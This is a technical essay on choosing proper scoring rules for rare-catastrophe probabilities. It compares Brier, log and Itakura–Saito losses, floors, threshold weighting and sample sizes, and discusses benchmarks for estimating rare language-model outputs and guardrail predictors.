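When the true probability of an explosion is 0.001, answering 0 has the same expected Brier loss as answering 0.002, and a lower expected loss than any answer above 0.002. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* that for every true probability below one half, 0 scores better than any answer more than twice the true probability. They also use 0.001 as their example, because it is close to the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. Under the log score, answering 0 has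 an infinite expected loss, because explosions sometimes happen.

### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Stephen Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score for this reason. In his main example, an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0 while another always gives it 25%. Their Brier divergences are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the first forecaster scores better despite ruling out an event that sometimes happens. The first forecaster also scores better if the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and the forecasts are 0 and 1 in 400. Jewson thinks we intuitively compare small probabilities by their ratio, not their difference. He recommends the likelihood, which is the probability that a forecaster gave to everything that happened. Its logarithm is the total log score.

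Jewson acknowledges that this argument is an appeal to intuition and not a proof. He also limits it to people who don't know in advance what decisions they will base on the forecasts. Those who do know may be able to compare forecasts by the decisions they lead to.

His claim that the likelihood favors the second forecaster in every sample is too strong. In a sample without the event, the forecaster who answered 0 has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. If the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 37% of samples of 1,000 cases contain no event. An experimenter who knows the reference answer avoids this problem by using the divergence.

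The Brier score is proper, which guarantees only that the right answer does best on average. Both of Jewson's forecasters are wrong, and a third who gave the right answer, 10%, would beat them both. Properness doesn't determine how wrong answers rank against each other, and nearly every model in a test will be wrong to some extent.

The Brier score is also bounded, so no single outcome can add more than 1 to the loss. Under the log score, a model that rounds one answer down to 0 has an infinite expected loss even if its other 9,999 answers are perfect. Serafini and colleagues mention a similar complaint from seismology, that a few observations can influence likelihood-based comparisons too much.

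A decision may also depend on absolute errors. Suppose a company needs one repair crew for each explosion and expects 10,000 storm runs at a risk of 0.001 each. It will need about ten crews. An answer of 0 leaves it ten crews short, and an answer of 0.0025 leaves it with 15 too many. If a missing crew costs as much as an idle one, 0 is the better answer, as the Brier score implies. Selten (1998) defends the Brier score more abstractly in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, by proving that it is the only rule, apart from changes of scale and starting point, with four properties he considers desirable.

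The infinite loss under the log score makes sense for someone who could be ruined. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a gambler who bets at even odds, putting a share q of their money on an event and the rest against it. The average log growth of the gambler's wealth is the log score plus a constant. A gambler who puts nothing on an event loses everything the first time it happens.

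Neyman recommends the log score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths, and that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. A guardrail against catastrophes is much more like an alarm system than like the company hiring repair crews.

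### Is the log score harsher on underestimates?

Many people believe that the log score punishes underestimates of a risk more than overestimates. For errors of the same ratio, the opposite is true unless the answer is 0 or extremely close to it. When p and q are both small, (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is close to q − p, so the log divergence is approximately

p ln(p/q) + q − p.

The penalty for a tenfold underestimate is therefore p(ln 10 + 0.1 − 1), or about 1.4p. The penalty for a tenfold overestimate is p(10 − 1 − ln 10), or about 6.7p, nearly five times as large. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.81p² and 81p², so the overestimate's penalty is 100 times as large. Both scores penalize the overestimate more, but the imbalance is much smaller under the log score.

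Under the log score, the penalty for an underestimate grows so slowly that, if the reference answer is 0.001, an answer of one in a billion receives about the same penalty as an answer of 0.0165. The log loss becomes infinite only at exactly 0.

The log score penalizes underestimating a small probability more than overestimating it by the same absolute amount. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when two answers miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score favors the more uncertain one, while the Brier score treats them equally. If the true probability is 0.001, answers of 0.0001 and 0.0019 are both off by 0.0009, but the expected log score penalty is 0.00140 nats for the first and only 0.00026 for the second. Even an answer of 0.003, which is more than twice as far off, has a penalty of just 0.00090 nats.

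For rare catastrophes, the ratio between an answer and the reference answer is usually a more useful measure of error than the difference. If the reference answer is 0.001, an answer that is too low by a factor of a million differs from it by less than 0.001.

The log score is better than the Brier score at detecting small errors in small probabilities. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that, for small errors, the divergence is about half the squared error times a factor that depends on the rule. For the Brier score, the factor is always 2. For the log score, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 1,000 at 0.001. The spherical score, another proper rule, divides the probability given to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its factor falls from about 2.8 at 0.5 to about 1 near zero, so it is a poor choice for rare events.

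### Why a floor doesn't fix the log score

Language models sometimes answer "0%", which can give an infinite loss under the log score, and a single infinite loss makes an average useless. Researchers often avoid this by setting a floor and scoring any lower probability as if it were equal to the floor. This can distort the score in ways that depend on where they set the floor.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) trained a language model to search for news and forecast events. The main experiments rewarded it with the Brier score, which needs no floor on probabilities. For a comparison using the log score, the researchers raised the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.001 whenever it was lower. They prove that this floor makes the score improper.

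Suppose the true probability of an explosion, p, is below 0.001. If an explosion happens, a model that answered 0 and a model that answered p both score ln 0.001, because the floor applies to both. If no explosion happens, the model that answered 0 scores ln 1 = 0, while the model that answered p scores ln(1 − p), which is slightly below zero. Answering 0 is therefore never worse than answering p, and usually better.

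The problem extends above the floor. With a floor of f, the expected score for answering 0 is p ln f. For an honest answer above the floor, it is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ p ln p − p.

Answering 0 is therefore better when ln f > ln p − 1, which means when

p < e × f,

where e is about 2.718. With a floor of 0.001, a model does best by reporting any true probability below about 0.0027 as 0. At a true probability of 0.002, for example, the honest answer has an expected score of −0.0144, and 0 has −0.0138.

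A model trained on this score would learn to answer 0 for every plant without the clue, even though the Bayes-optimal probability is about 0.0005. Lowering the floor to one in a million lowers the cutoff to about 2.7 in a million but doesn't remove it.

Researchers can instead apply the floor to the model's whole answer before scoring it. Tammet and colleagues clip every answer to the range from 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶. All answers of one in a million or less then get the same score, whatever happens, so a model gains nothing by exaggerating how unlikely an event is. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, so an honest answer does as well as any other but may tie with dishonest ones. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a similarly clipped Brier score.

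This floor also removes the severe penalty for answering 0 when the risk is real. When the reference answer is 0.001, an answer of 0 now receives a penalty of 5.9 thousandths of a nat, which is less than the 6.7 thousandths for an answer of 0.01.

A floor may appear to work well on real questions because some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) shows that these errors can give an answer raised to the floor a better log score than the true probability. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event with a true probability of 0.001 will appear to happen about 1.1% of the time, and an answer of 0.01 will get a better log score on average than the correct answer. The paper cites an error rate of 1–5% for questions resolved by an AI search tool. Simulated outcomes are known exactly, so this isn't a reason to use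 a floor in a synthetic test.

The experimenter could instead ask for the logarithm of the probability, so that rounding can't turn a small probability into 0. If a model still assigns an event a probability of 0, the experimenter can report how often this happens separately from the model's average score.

### How averages hide rare events

An average score can be misleading even when the score for each question is accurate. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance of happening and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who always gives these base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first half and 0.0475 on the second.

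Suppose one forecaster learns to predict every rare event perfectly but still answers 50% on the common ones. Their average score is 0.125. Another forecaster learns nothing about the rare events but improves their score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.15. Their average is about 0.1, so the second forecaster looks better.

The log score narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the ranking. If the second forecaster reaches 0.15 by giving calibrated answers of about 82% and 18%, their average log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the forecaster who predicts every rare event.

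The effect is much stronger for catastrophes. If the rare events had a probability of 0.001, perfect foresight about all of them would improve the average Brier score by only 0.0005. A forecaster could gain as much by lowering their Brier score on the common events from 0.25 to 0.249.

The choice of score matters more when the experimenter compares answers with known probabilities. Under the Brier score, the penalty for answering 0.51 when the reference answer is 0.5 is 100 millionths, over 100 times the penalty for answering 0.0001 when the reference answer is 0.001. Under the log score, the penalty for the first error is 0.2 thousandths of a nat, only a seventh of the penalty for the second.

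Checking calibration alone doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the candidates. A model that answers 0.001 for every plant is also calibrated, though it ignores the clue. The experimenter should therefore average the scores for catastrophes separately from those for common events, and check whether the model gives higher probabilities for plants with the clue.

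### Scores as averages over decision thresholds

A guardrail's decision depends only on whether a probability is above its threshold. Suppose an explosion causes a loss of 1, and blocking a run causes a loss of c, whether or not the run was dangerous. The guardrail should then block whenever the probability of an explosion is above c. Compared with perfect foresight, it loses an extra c when it blocks a harmless run and an extra 1 − c when it allows an explosion. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains what a threshold implies about how bad these mistakes are relative to each other. For a threshold of 0.005, the ratio is 0.005/0.995, so blocking a harmless run is 1/199 as bad as allowing an explosion.

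Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds c from 0 to 1. The rules differ only in their weights. The weight is a constant 2 for the Brier score and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the log score, which is much higher near 0 and 1.

We can check this for a run without an explosion. Guardrails with thresholds below q block the run needlessly, and each loses c. Adding up their losses with the two sets of weights gives

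∫₀^q 2c dc = q² and ∫₀^q c/(c(1 − c)) dc = −ln(1 − q),

which are the Brier loss and the log loss.

A wrong answer changes a guardrail's decision only if the threshold lies between the wrong answer and the right one. At such a threshold, the wrong decision costs |p − c| on average. The divergence is therefore

D(p, q) = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds c between p and q,

where w(c) is the weight. This explains why both scores are harder on overestimates. At a reference answer of 0.001, a tenfold underestimate matters only for thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001, while a tenfold overestimate matters for thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, a range ten times as wide.

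*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the Brier score gives a threshold of 0.9 as much weight as one of 0.05, even for someone who uses only one of them. Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 get 80% of its weight, and those between 0.001 and 0.01 get 0.9%. The log score gives the lower range about half as much weight as the higher one. Flores and colleagues explain that the log score weights thresholds evenly on the log-odds scale. The Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of p to q, puts even more weight on tiny thresholds.

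When users know roughly which thresholds they will use, they can choose the weights to match. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends this for medical risk models. Flores and colleagues offer a simple version that counts only thresholds between two limits, a and b. The experimenter moves any value outside this range to the nearest limit, an operation written as "clip", and calculates

(o − clip(q))² − (o − clip(o))²,

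where o is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Dividing by b − a turns the total into an average, up to a constant factor.

The researchers tested this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors often recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen when a patient's risk is above a threshold, which guidelines put between 1.66% and 3%. The researchers trained one version of a standard machine-learning model with a 2% threshold in mind. Its Brier score was 0.0415, much worse than the ordinary version's 0.0263. When the score counted only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the 2% version did better, with 0.000545 against 0.000662. The ranking under the log score also reversed when it was restricted to those thresholds.

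The same can happen with a guardrail. Suppose the Bayes-optimal probability for a plant with the clue is 0.0085, and operators will use thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01. One model doesn't use the clue and outputs 0.001, while another gives too much weight to it and outputs 0.05.

| Scoring rule | Divergence for an answer of 0.001 | Divergence for an answer of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, in millionths | 56 | 1,722 |
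| Log score, in thousandths of a nat | 10.7 | 27.3 |
| Brier score limited to thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01, in millionths | 56 | 2 |

The ordinary Brier score and the log score both rank the lower answer first. But with a threshold of 0.005, a guardrail using the lower answer would wrongly let the plant operate, while one using the higher answer would correctly stop it. Only the limited score ranks the two models by how useful they are to these operators.

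The limited score treats all answers above 0.01 alike, so a model could answer 0.9 for the plant and lose no more than if it had answered 0.05. This is harmless while the operators keep their thresholds within the range, but the score would be a poor guide if they later raised them above it.

Comparing methods at a single threshold can hide even more of the difference between them. Tammet and colleagues simulated a system that combines two estimates of the chance that an answer is faulty, then either releases the answer or sends it to a human reviewer. At a threshold of one half, four ways of combining the estimates did equally well to four decimal places. At a threshold of 0.2, some of them had an average loss of 0.182, compared with 0.165 for the correct method.

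An experimenter who doesn't know the threshold can plot each model's loss at every threshold in a Murphy diagram. If one model has a lower loss at every threshold, it scores better under every proper scoring rule, so the experimenter doesn't need to choose between Brier and log. If the curves cross, the choice depends on which thresholds people are likely to use.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 limits the rise in the log-odds of harm, so its threshold depends on the background risk. If it allows the odds to rise tenfold, it withholds an answer once the risk reaches about 1 in 100,000 when the background risk is 1 in a million, and about 1 in 100 when the background risk is 1 in 1,000. The Brier score gives almost no weight to thresholds this low, so the log score is better for testing such a guardrail's predictor.

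## Which score treats one in a thousand and one in a billion alike?

Suppose the world generator also draws a second type of plant, in which only 2 of every 100 million have a shared line. For these plants, the Bayes-optimal probability of an explosion in a storm, p, is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand. A model that answers p/10 for both types makes the same relative error on each. Its Brier divergence is 0.81p², which is a trillion times smaller for the rarer explosion. Its log divergence is about 1.4p, which is a million times smaller.

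An average score over both types of explosion almost entirely reflects accuracy on the more common one. Under the log score, answering 0.0011 instead of 0.001 for one plant adds as much penalty as 3,000 tenfold underestimates of a one-in-a-billion risk. Under the Brier score, it adds as much penalty as 12 billion such underestimates.

That weighting makes some sense if all the explosions are equally bad, because an explosion that is a million times as likely causes a million times as much expected harm. It fits poorly if the rarest pathways lead to the largest disasters. Small probabilities also matter more when there are many chances for a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance could still happen many times.

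### A loss that depends only on the ratio

The Itakura–Saito loss from answering q when the reference answer is p is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the reference answer p to the model's estimate q. A tenfold underestimate therefore gives a loss of 10 − ln 10 − 1, or about 6.7, whether the reference answer is one in a thousand or one in a billion. A tenfold overestimate gives 0.1 + ln 10 − 1, or about 1.4. For small probabilities, dividing the log divergence by p gives the Itakura–Saito loss with p and q swapped, so the log divergence is about 1.4p for a tenfold underestimate and 6.7p for a tenfold overestimate.

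Itakura and Saito introduced the loss in a 1968 paper on telephony, and audio researchers still use it because quiet sounds can matter as much as loud ones. *Algorithms for nonnegative matrix factorization with the beta-divergence* (2010) describes an analysis of a piano recording in which researchers used the Itakura–Saito loss to accurately separate out the sound of the hammers hitting the strings and the faint background noise. With squared error or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they lost these sounds or got badly degraded versions.

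The Itakura–Saito loss also heavily penalizes errors that the log score barely penalizes. If the reference answer is 0.001 and a model answers one in 60 million, the log divergence is only about 0.01 nats, but the Itakura–Saito loss is about 60,000. It penalizes large overestimates much less. Answering one in a thousand when the risk is one in a billion gives a loss of 12.8, while the opposite mistake gives a loss of about a million.

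*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) uses counts of people in different countries to illustrate a drawback of ignoring scale. A score that removes the effect of population size gives more weight to each person in a small country. Similarly, a score that ignores the scale of probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion risk as much weight as a one-in-a-thousand risk, so the experimenter needs a reason to care about both equally.

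### A family of scores

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) puts squared error and the Itakura–Saito loss into one family of scores with an adjustable balance between underestimates and overestimates. Following *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005), the paper defines each score by the weight it gives to each decision threshold t. In this family, the weight is (t + ε)^(−α).

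A larger α puts more weight on low thresholds, so it penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. When ε is zero, the divergence for a given relative error is proportional to p^(2−α), and the table gives the penalties as multiples of this factor.

| α | Equivalent score | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Penalty for the same relative error if p is a million times smaller |
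|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the squared error | 0.405 | 40.5 | A trillion times smaller |
| 1 | Log score, for small probabilities | 1.40 | 6.70 | A million times smaller |
| 1.5 | None in common use | 2.96 | 2.96 | A thousand times smaller |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.70 | 1.40 | The same |
| 3 | None in common use | 40.5 | 0.405 | A million times larger |

The table is symmetric around α = 1.5 because an underestimate by a given factor gets the same penalty at α as an overestimate by that factor gets at 3 − α.

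α = 2 is the only value that gives the same relative error the same score whatever the event's probability p. For other values, Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's divergence by p^(α−2) to cancel the effect of p. They can also multiply it by p^(−γ), where γ is a "rarity premium", to give rarer events more weight. With γ = 1, an event that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much for the same relative error.

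For neutral comparisons of methods, they suggest α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and for a "catastrophic-risk audit", an α of 3 to 6 and a γ of 1 to 2. Those higher values of α penalize large underestimates far more than large overestimates. At α = 4 and γ = 0, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 1/6, while the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is about 284. A model that assigns probability 1 to every catastrophe would therefore beat one that is exactly right 999 times in 1,000 and ten times too low once. The score is still proper, so perfect answers would beat both, but it is a bad way to compare imperfect models.

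The other parameter, ε, keeps the loss finite when a model assigns a real risk a probability of 0. Without ε, that loss would be infinite for any α of 1 or more. Unlike a floor on the log score, ε keeps the divergence proper, because every threshold still has a positive weight.

However, ε also determines the penalty for answering 0, which is roughly p/ε at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu's rule of thumb is to set ε to a hundredth of the smallest reference answer divided by the largest relative error of interest. If the smallest reference answer is one in a billion and the largest error of interest is a thousandfold, ε is 10⁻¹⁴. The penalty for answering 0 is then about 100,000 for a one-in-a-billion risk and 100 billion for a one-in-a-thousand risk. The score no longer treats the two alike, which is another reason to count zeros separately.

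### A benchmark of rare events

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the Itakura–Saito loss to compare methods of estimating tiny probabilities. They fed eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings or jumbled Spanish, to small transformers with one, two or four layers. The methods estimated how often a transformer would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next.

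They estimated the true frequencies from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples for each transformer and kind of text. They then chose up to 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) model calls, so a given token would usually not appear in simple sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which changes the random text to make the target token more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the transformer's internal activity just before the output into two parts. It then pairs every sample's first part with every sample's second part, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion combinations. The method gives accurate answers only if the two parts are independent.

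Many estimates were 0, which made the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and kind of text to minimize the loss. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token using values of a, b and c fitted to the other tokens. On the four-layer transformer, the two importance-sampling methods then had average losses of 1.48 and 1.92, compared with 2.16 for QLD and 2.62 for the best constant answer. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if all its estimates were 11 times too high, or if all were 3.8 times too low.

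Parulekar and Liu object that fitting a, b and c requires the true frequencies, which nobody would have in practice. They reran the benchmark without this step, fixed a bug in QLD, and added their own method, GA-AMLS, which applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the transformer's internal activity. The table shows average losses with γ = 0.

| Transformer | α | QLD | GA-AMLS | Better of the two importance-sampling methods |
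|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.5 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 225 |
| One layer | 2 | 7.9 | 670 | 83,800 |
| Two layers | 1.5 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 443 |
| Two layers | 2 | 2,017 | 20,500 | 285,000 |
| Four layers | 1.5 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 380 |
| Four layers | 2 | 857 | 4,547 | 279,000 |

GA-AMLS does better than QLD at α = 1.5, although they are nearly tied on the two-layer transformer. At α = 2, QLD does better on all three models.

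The importance-sampling methods fell from first place to last, probably because their estimates of 0 now counted in full. Replacing each 0 with a small positive number, chosen without looking at the true frequencies, might reverse much of the drop.

Even the best results aren't very accurate. At α = 1.5, a method whose answers were all off by a factor of about 110 would get a loss of 17.3. The comparison also doesn't give the methods equal computing time. On the two-layer transformer, GA-AMLS took about 408 seconds per token and QLD took 1.3.

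### Why the ranking reversed

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS's estimates are closer to the truth overall but more scattered, and a few are far too low. These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, while another's are exactly right nine times in ten and 1,000 times too low the tenth time.

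| α | Always 100 times too high | Right nine times in ten, otherwise 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 16.2 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 99 |

At α = 2, the few severe underestimates account for the second method's entire loss. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) describes a similar trade-off in a related family of scores, where scores that are more sensitive to small probabilities are less robust.

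The ranking also depends on how rare the events are. For tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion samples, GA-AMLS had a loss of 18.6 on the four-layer transformer at α = 1.5, compared with 95.3 for QLD. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better, with a loss of 9.9 against 30.7 for GA-AMLS. A score that ignores scale gives each token the same weight, so the result depends on how many tokens of each rarity the experimenter includes.

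The rarest tokens also have the least reliable reference frequencies. A token with a frequency of one in a billion should appear only about four times in the samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu kept only tokens with at least 20 or 50 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer did better than QLD on every transformer at α = 1.5. Varying ε by a factor of 10,000 had much less effect on the comparison.

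A researcher who chose the score after seeing these results could make either method win. The same problem arises outside this benchmark. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) cites a result by Patton that two imperfect forecasts generally rank differently under different proper scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* gives a real example in which the ranking of two solar flare forecasts depends on how the score weights the thresholds.

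The experimenter should therefore fix α, γ and ε before seeing any results, based on how harmful each kind of error would be. Parulekar and Liu suggest choosing a factor and deciding how much worse it is to underestimate by that factor than to overestimate by it. For example, if operators think a tenfold underestimate is ten times as bad as a tenfold overestimate, α should be about 2.24.

The experimenter should also publish every answer with its reference answer, so that others can try different weights or plot the models' losses in a Murphy diagram. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that, for forecasts scored on outcomes, checking a finite set of thresholds is enough to establish whether one model does at least as well as another at every threshold.

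For each event, Yang and colleagues report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within, rather than the average error. For their own importance-sampling method on the language model GPT-2 Small, this figure averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, across events rarer than one in 10 million. The measure is easy to interpret, and a few extreme runs can't dominate it. But it isn't a proper score, and it leaves out the worst 5% of runs, which may matter most for a guardrail.

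### Scores and reference answers

At plants with separate lines, which make up 98 of every 100, the true frequency of explosions is exactly zero. The term −ln(p/q) is then infinite for any positive answer, so the Itakura–Saito loss can't distinguish between models at these plants.

Leaving out the safe plants would make things worse. The true frequency at all the remaining plants is 0.05, so a model would do best by always answering 0.05, which is 50 times the Bayes-optimal probability.

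A positive ε makes the loss finite. At α = 2, the Bayes-optimal probability still gives the lowest average loss, although the size of that loss depends on ε. At other values of α, the factor p^(α−2) causes another problem if γ = 0. At the safe plants, it is infinite when α is below 2 and zero when α is above 2. When it is zero, only the dangerous plants count, and the best answer is again 0.05.

The factor can distort the results even when every true frequency is positive. Suppose storms cause an explosion in one in a million runs at plants with separate lines. The Bayes-optimal probability is still about 0.001. If the experimenter multiplies each plant's divergence by a weight w(p) that depends on its true frequency, however, the best answer becomes

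E[w(p) × p] / E[w(p)],

where E is the average over the posterior. At α = 1.5, each plant with separate lines counts about 224 times as much as a plant with a shared line. The best answer falls to 5.6 in a million, about 180 times too low.

Parulekar and Liu correctly point out that the weights don't reward misreporting a known frequency. The weights do reward misreporting when the frequency is uncertain. The Itakura–Saito loss needs no extra weight, so it avoids this distortion. Squared error between logarithms, another common measure, has a similar problem. The answer that minimizes it here would be about 1.2 in a million.

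These problems disappear when the reference is the Bayes-optimal probability. It is above zero whenever the prior allows the pathway and the data don't rule it out. The weight also can't distort the best answer, because the reference for each plant is a single number determined by the evidence. Suppose a model ignores the clue that two pumps slowed down at the same moment, and answers 0.001 instead of 0.0085. Its Itakura–Saito loss is about 5.3. At a plant of the rarer type, the same clue raises the right answer from one in a billion to one in 100 million, and ignoring it gives a loss of 6.7. The score therefore penalizes the same reasoning error about equally at both types of plant.

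A drawback of the Itakura–Saito loss is that it is much more sensitive to the prior for the rarest pathways. Suppose the experimenter has little basis for saying that 2 in 100 million plants have a shared line, and a model that reasons correctly starts from 0.2 in 100 million. The Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7, while the log divergence is about one billionth of a nat. The experimenter should therefore use this loss only with a prior that the model could have known. An approximate posterior that drops the pathway is even worse, because the reference answer becomes zero and the loss is again infinite for every positive answer.

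Scoring single outcomes with the Itakura–Saito loss is much less practical. The usual sum over thresholds is infinite even for a run without an explosion, because the weight 1/t² grows so quickly near zero. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) studies a family of scores with weights t^(a−1)(1 − t)^(b−1), which are strictly proper when a and b are positive. The log score is the limit as both approach zero, and the Itakura–Saito loss lies beyond that limit. Removing the infinite part, which is the same for every answer, leaves the usable loss

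o/q + ln q,

where o is 1 if the explosion happens and 0 otherwise.

A single explosion then adds 1/q to the loss, which is a billion for an answer of one in a billion. Even if the model's answers are exactly right, the standard deviation of the loss from one run is about 32 when the risk is one in a thousand and 32,000 when it is one in a billion. In an average over both types of plant, noise from the one-in-a-billion type would dominate. Most samples would contain no explosion at that type, and in those samples a tenfold underestimate of its risk would give a loss 2.3 lower per run than the right answer.

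For rare events such as earthquakes, *Who has the best probabilities?* suggests a reward of 1 − q + o ln q, which corresponds to α = 1. An event then lowers the reward of a forecaster who answered one in a billion by about 21 instead of a billion, though a forecaster who answers 0 can still lose an infinite amount.

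## How many catastrophes or worlds does a test need?

Under a proper scoring rule, the right answer scores best on average, but a test with few catastrophes may not show which answer is right. Earthquake forecasters have the same problem. Serafini and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical comparison of two forecasts over 10,000 cases, each with a 0.001 chance of an earthquake. One forecast always gives the right probability, and the other always gives a third of it. A forecast counts as better only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores excludes zero.

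| Scoring rule | Right forecast wins | Rival wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 21% | 0.05% | 79% |
| Log score | 30% | 0.05% | 70% |

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians often aim for 80%. With the same kind of confidence interval, reaching 80% would take about 60,000 cases under the Brier score and 42,000 under the log score.

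### Why the two scores barely differ

The log score penalizes very low answers much more than the Brier score does, but it won't necessarily pick the right forecast far more often. Each forecast gives the same probability in all 10,000 cases, so the difference between their scores depends only on how many earthquakes happen. Under either rule, each additional earthquake improves the higher forecast's score relative to the lower one's by a fixed amount. The two rules can differ only in how many earthquakes it takes for the forecasts' scores to be equal.

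The expected number of earthquakes is 10 under the right forecast and 3.3 under its rival. Under the Brier score, the two forecasts tie at the midpoint, 6.7 earthquakes. Under the log score, they tie at about (10 − 3.3)/ln 3, or 6.1. After allowing for chance, the right forecast needs at least 13 earthquakes to win under the Brier score and 12 under the log score. Its chances of winning are therefore 21% and 30%, and the difference is the probability of exactly 12 earthquakes.

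The log score isn't always more powerful than the Brier score. If the lower forecast is right, both scores identify it 15% of the time, and with 20,000 cases the log score is conclusive less often than the Brier score.

### The sample size for the plants

Suppose an experimenter wants to show that always answering 0.001 is better than always answering 0. They draw n plants without the clue, simulate one storm at each, and use the Brier score. At each plant, the loss from answering 0 minus the loss from answering 0.001 is

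o² − (0.001 − o)² = 0.002o − 0.000001,

where o is 1 if the plant explodes and 0 otherwise. This difference has a mean of 1 millionth and a standard deviation of 0.002 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or 63.2 millionths. Averaging over n plants divides the standard deviation by √n.

A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. If the average difference roughly follows a normal distribution, 80% power requires its mean to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times its standard deviation, so

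n = (2.80 × 63.2)² ≈ 31,300.

If the experimenter knows each plant's true frequency p, they can use p in place of o. The mean stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.002 × 0.007, or 14 millionths, and

n = (2.80 × 14)² ≈ 1,540.

If they know the Bayes-optimal probability, the difference is exactly one millionth at every plant, so one plant is enough to detect it. They would still want more plants to see how the models respond to other evidence, such as the pumps slowing together.

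Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove the general result behind these figures. Replacing an outcome with a less noisy quantity that has the same mean leaves the expected difference between two forecasts' scores unchanged and reduces its variance. They illustrate this with 1,000 simulated forecasts of how much a price will fluctuate. The true model led three simpler ones by at most about one standard error when they scored the forecasts against each day's squared price change, and by 3.5 to 4 standard errors when they used a more precise measure built from five-minute price changes.

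The first two sample sizes for the plants have something in common. Among 31,300 storm outcomes, we expect about 31 explosions, and among 1,540 plants, we expect about 31 with a shared line. Always answering 0 scores better only if the sample has fewer than half the expected number of these positive cases. If we expect K of them, the right answer has a margin of K/2, while the count varies by about √K. Setting the margin to 2.80 times √K gives

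K = (2 × 2.80)² ≈ 31.

This number doesn't depend on how rare the catastrophe is. For the rarer type of plant, where the risk is one in a billion, the experimenter would need about 31 billion outcomes or 1.6 billion plants with known frequencies.

Tests on common events can be much smaller. *Who has the best probabilities?* gives the example of a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on events with a 50% chance. After 400 questions, this forecaster has about a 2% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities.

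The experimenter must also give both models the same plants and storms. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, explains that separate confidence intervals for two Brier scores can easily miss a small but consistent advantage, and instead tests the difference in scores on each question. At the plants, explosions raise both models' losses almost equally, so most of the noise cancels. The comparison would take about 16 billion outcomes per model if each had a separate sample of storms, instead of 31,300 shared outcomes.

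### Where the approximation fails

The normal approximation slightly overestimates how many outcomes this comparison needs. With the exact confidence interval that Serafini and colleagues used, about 25,000 would be enough.

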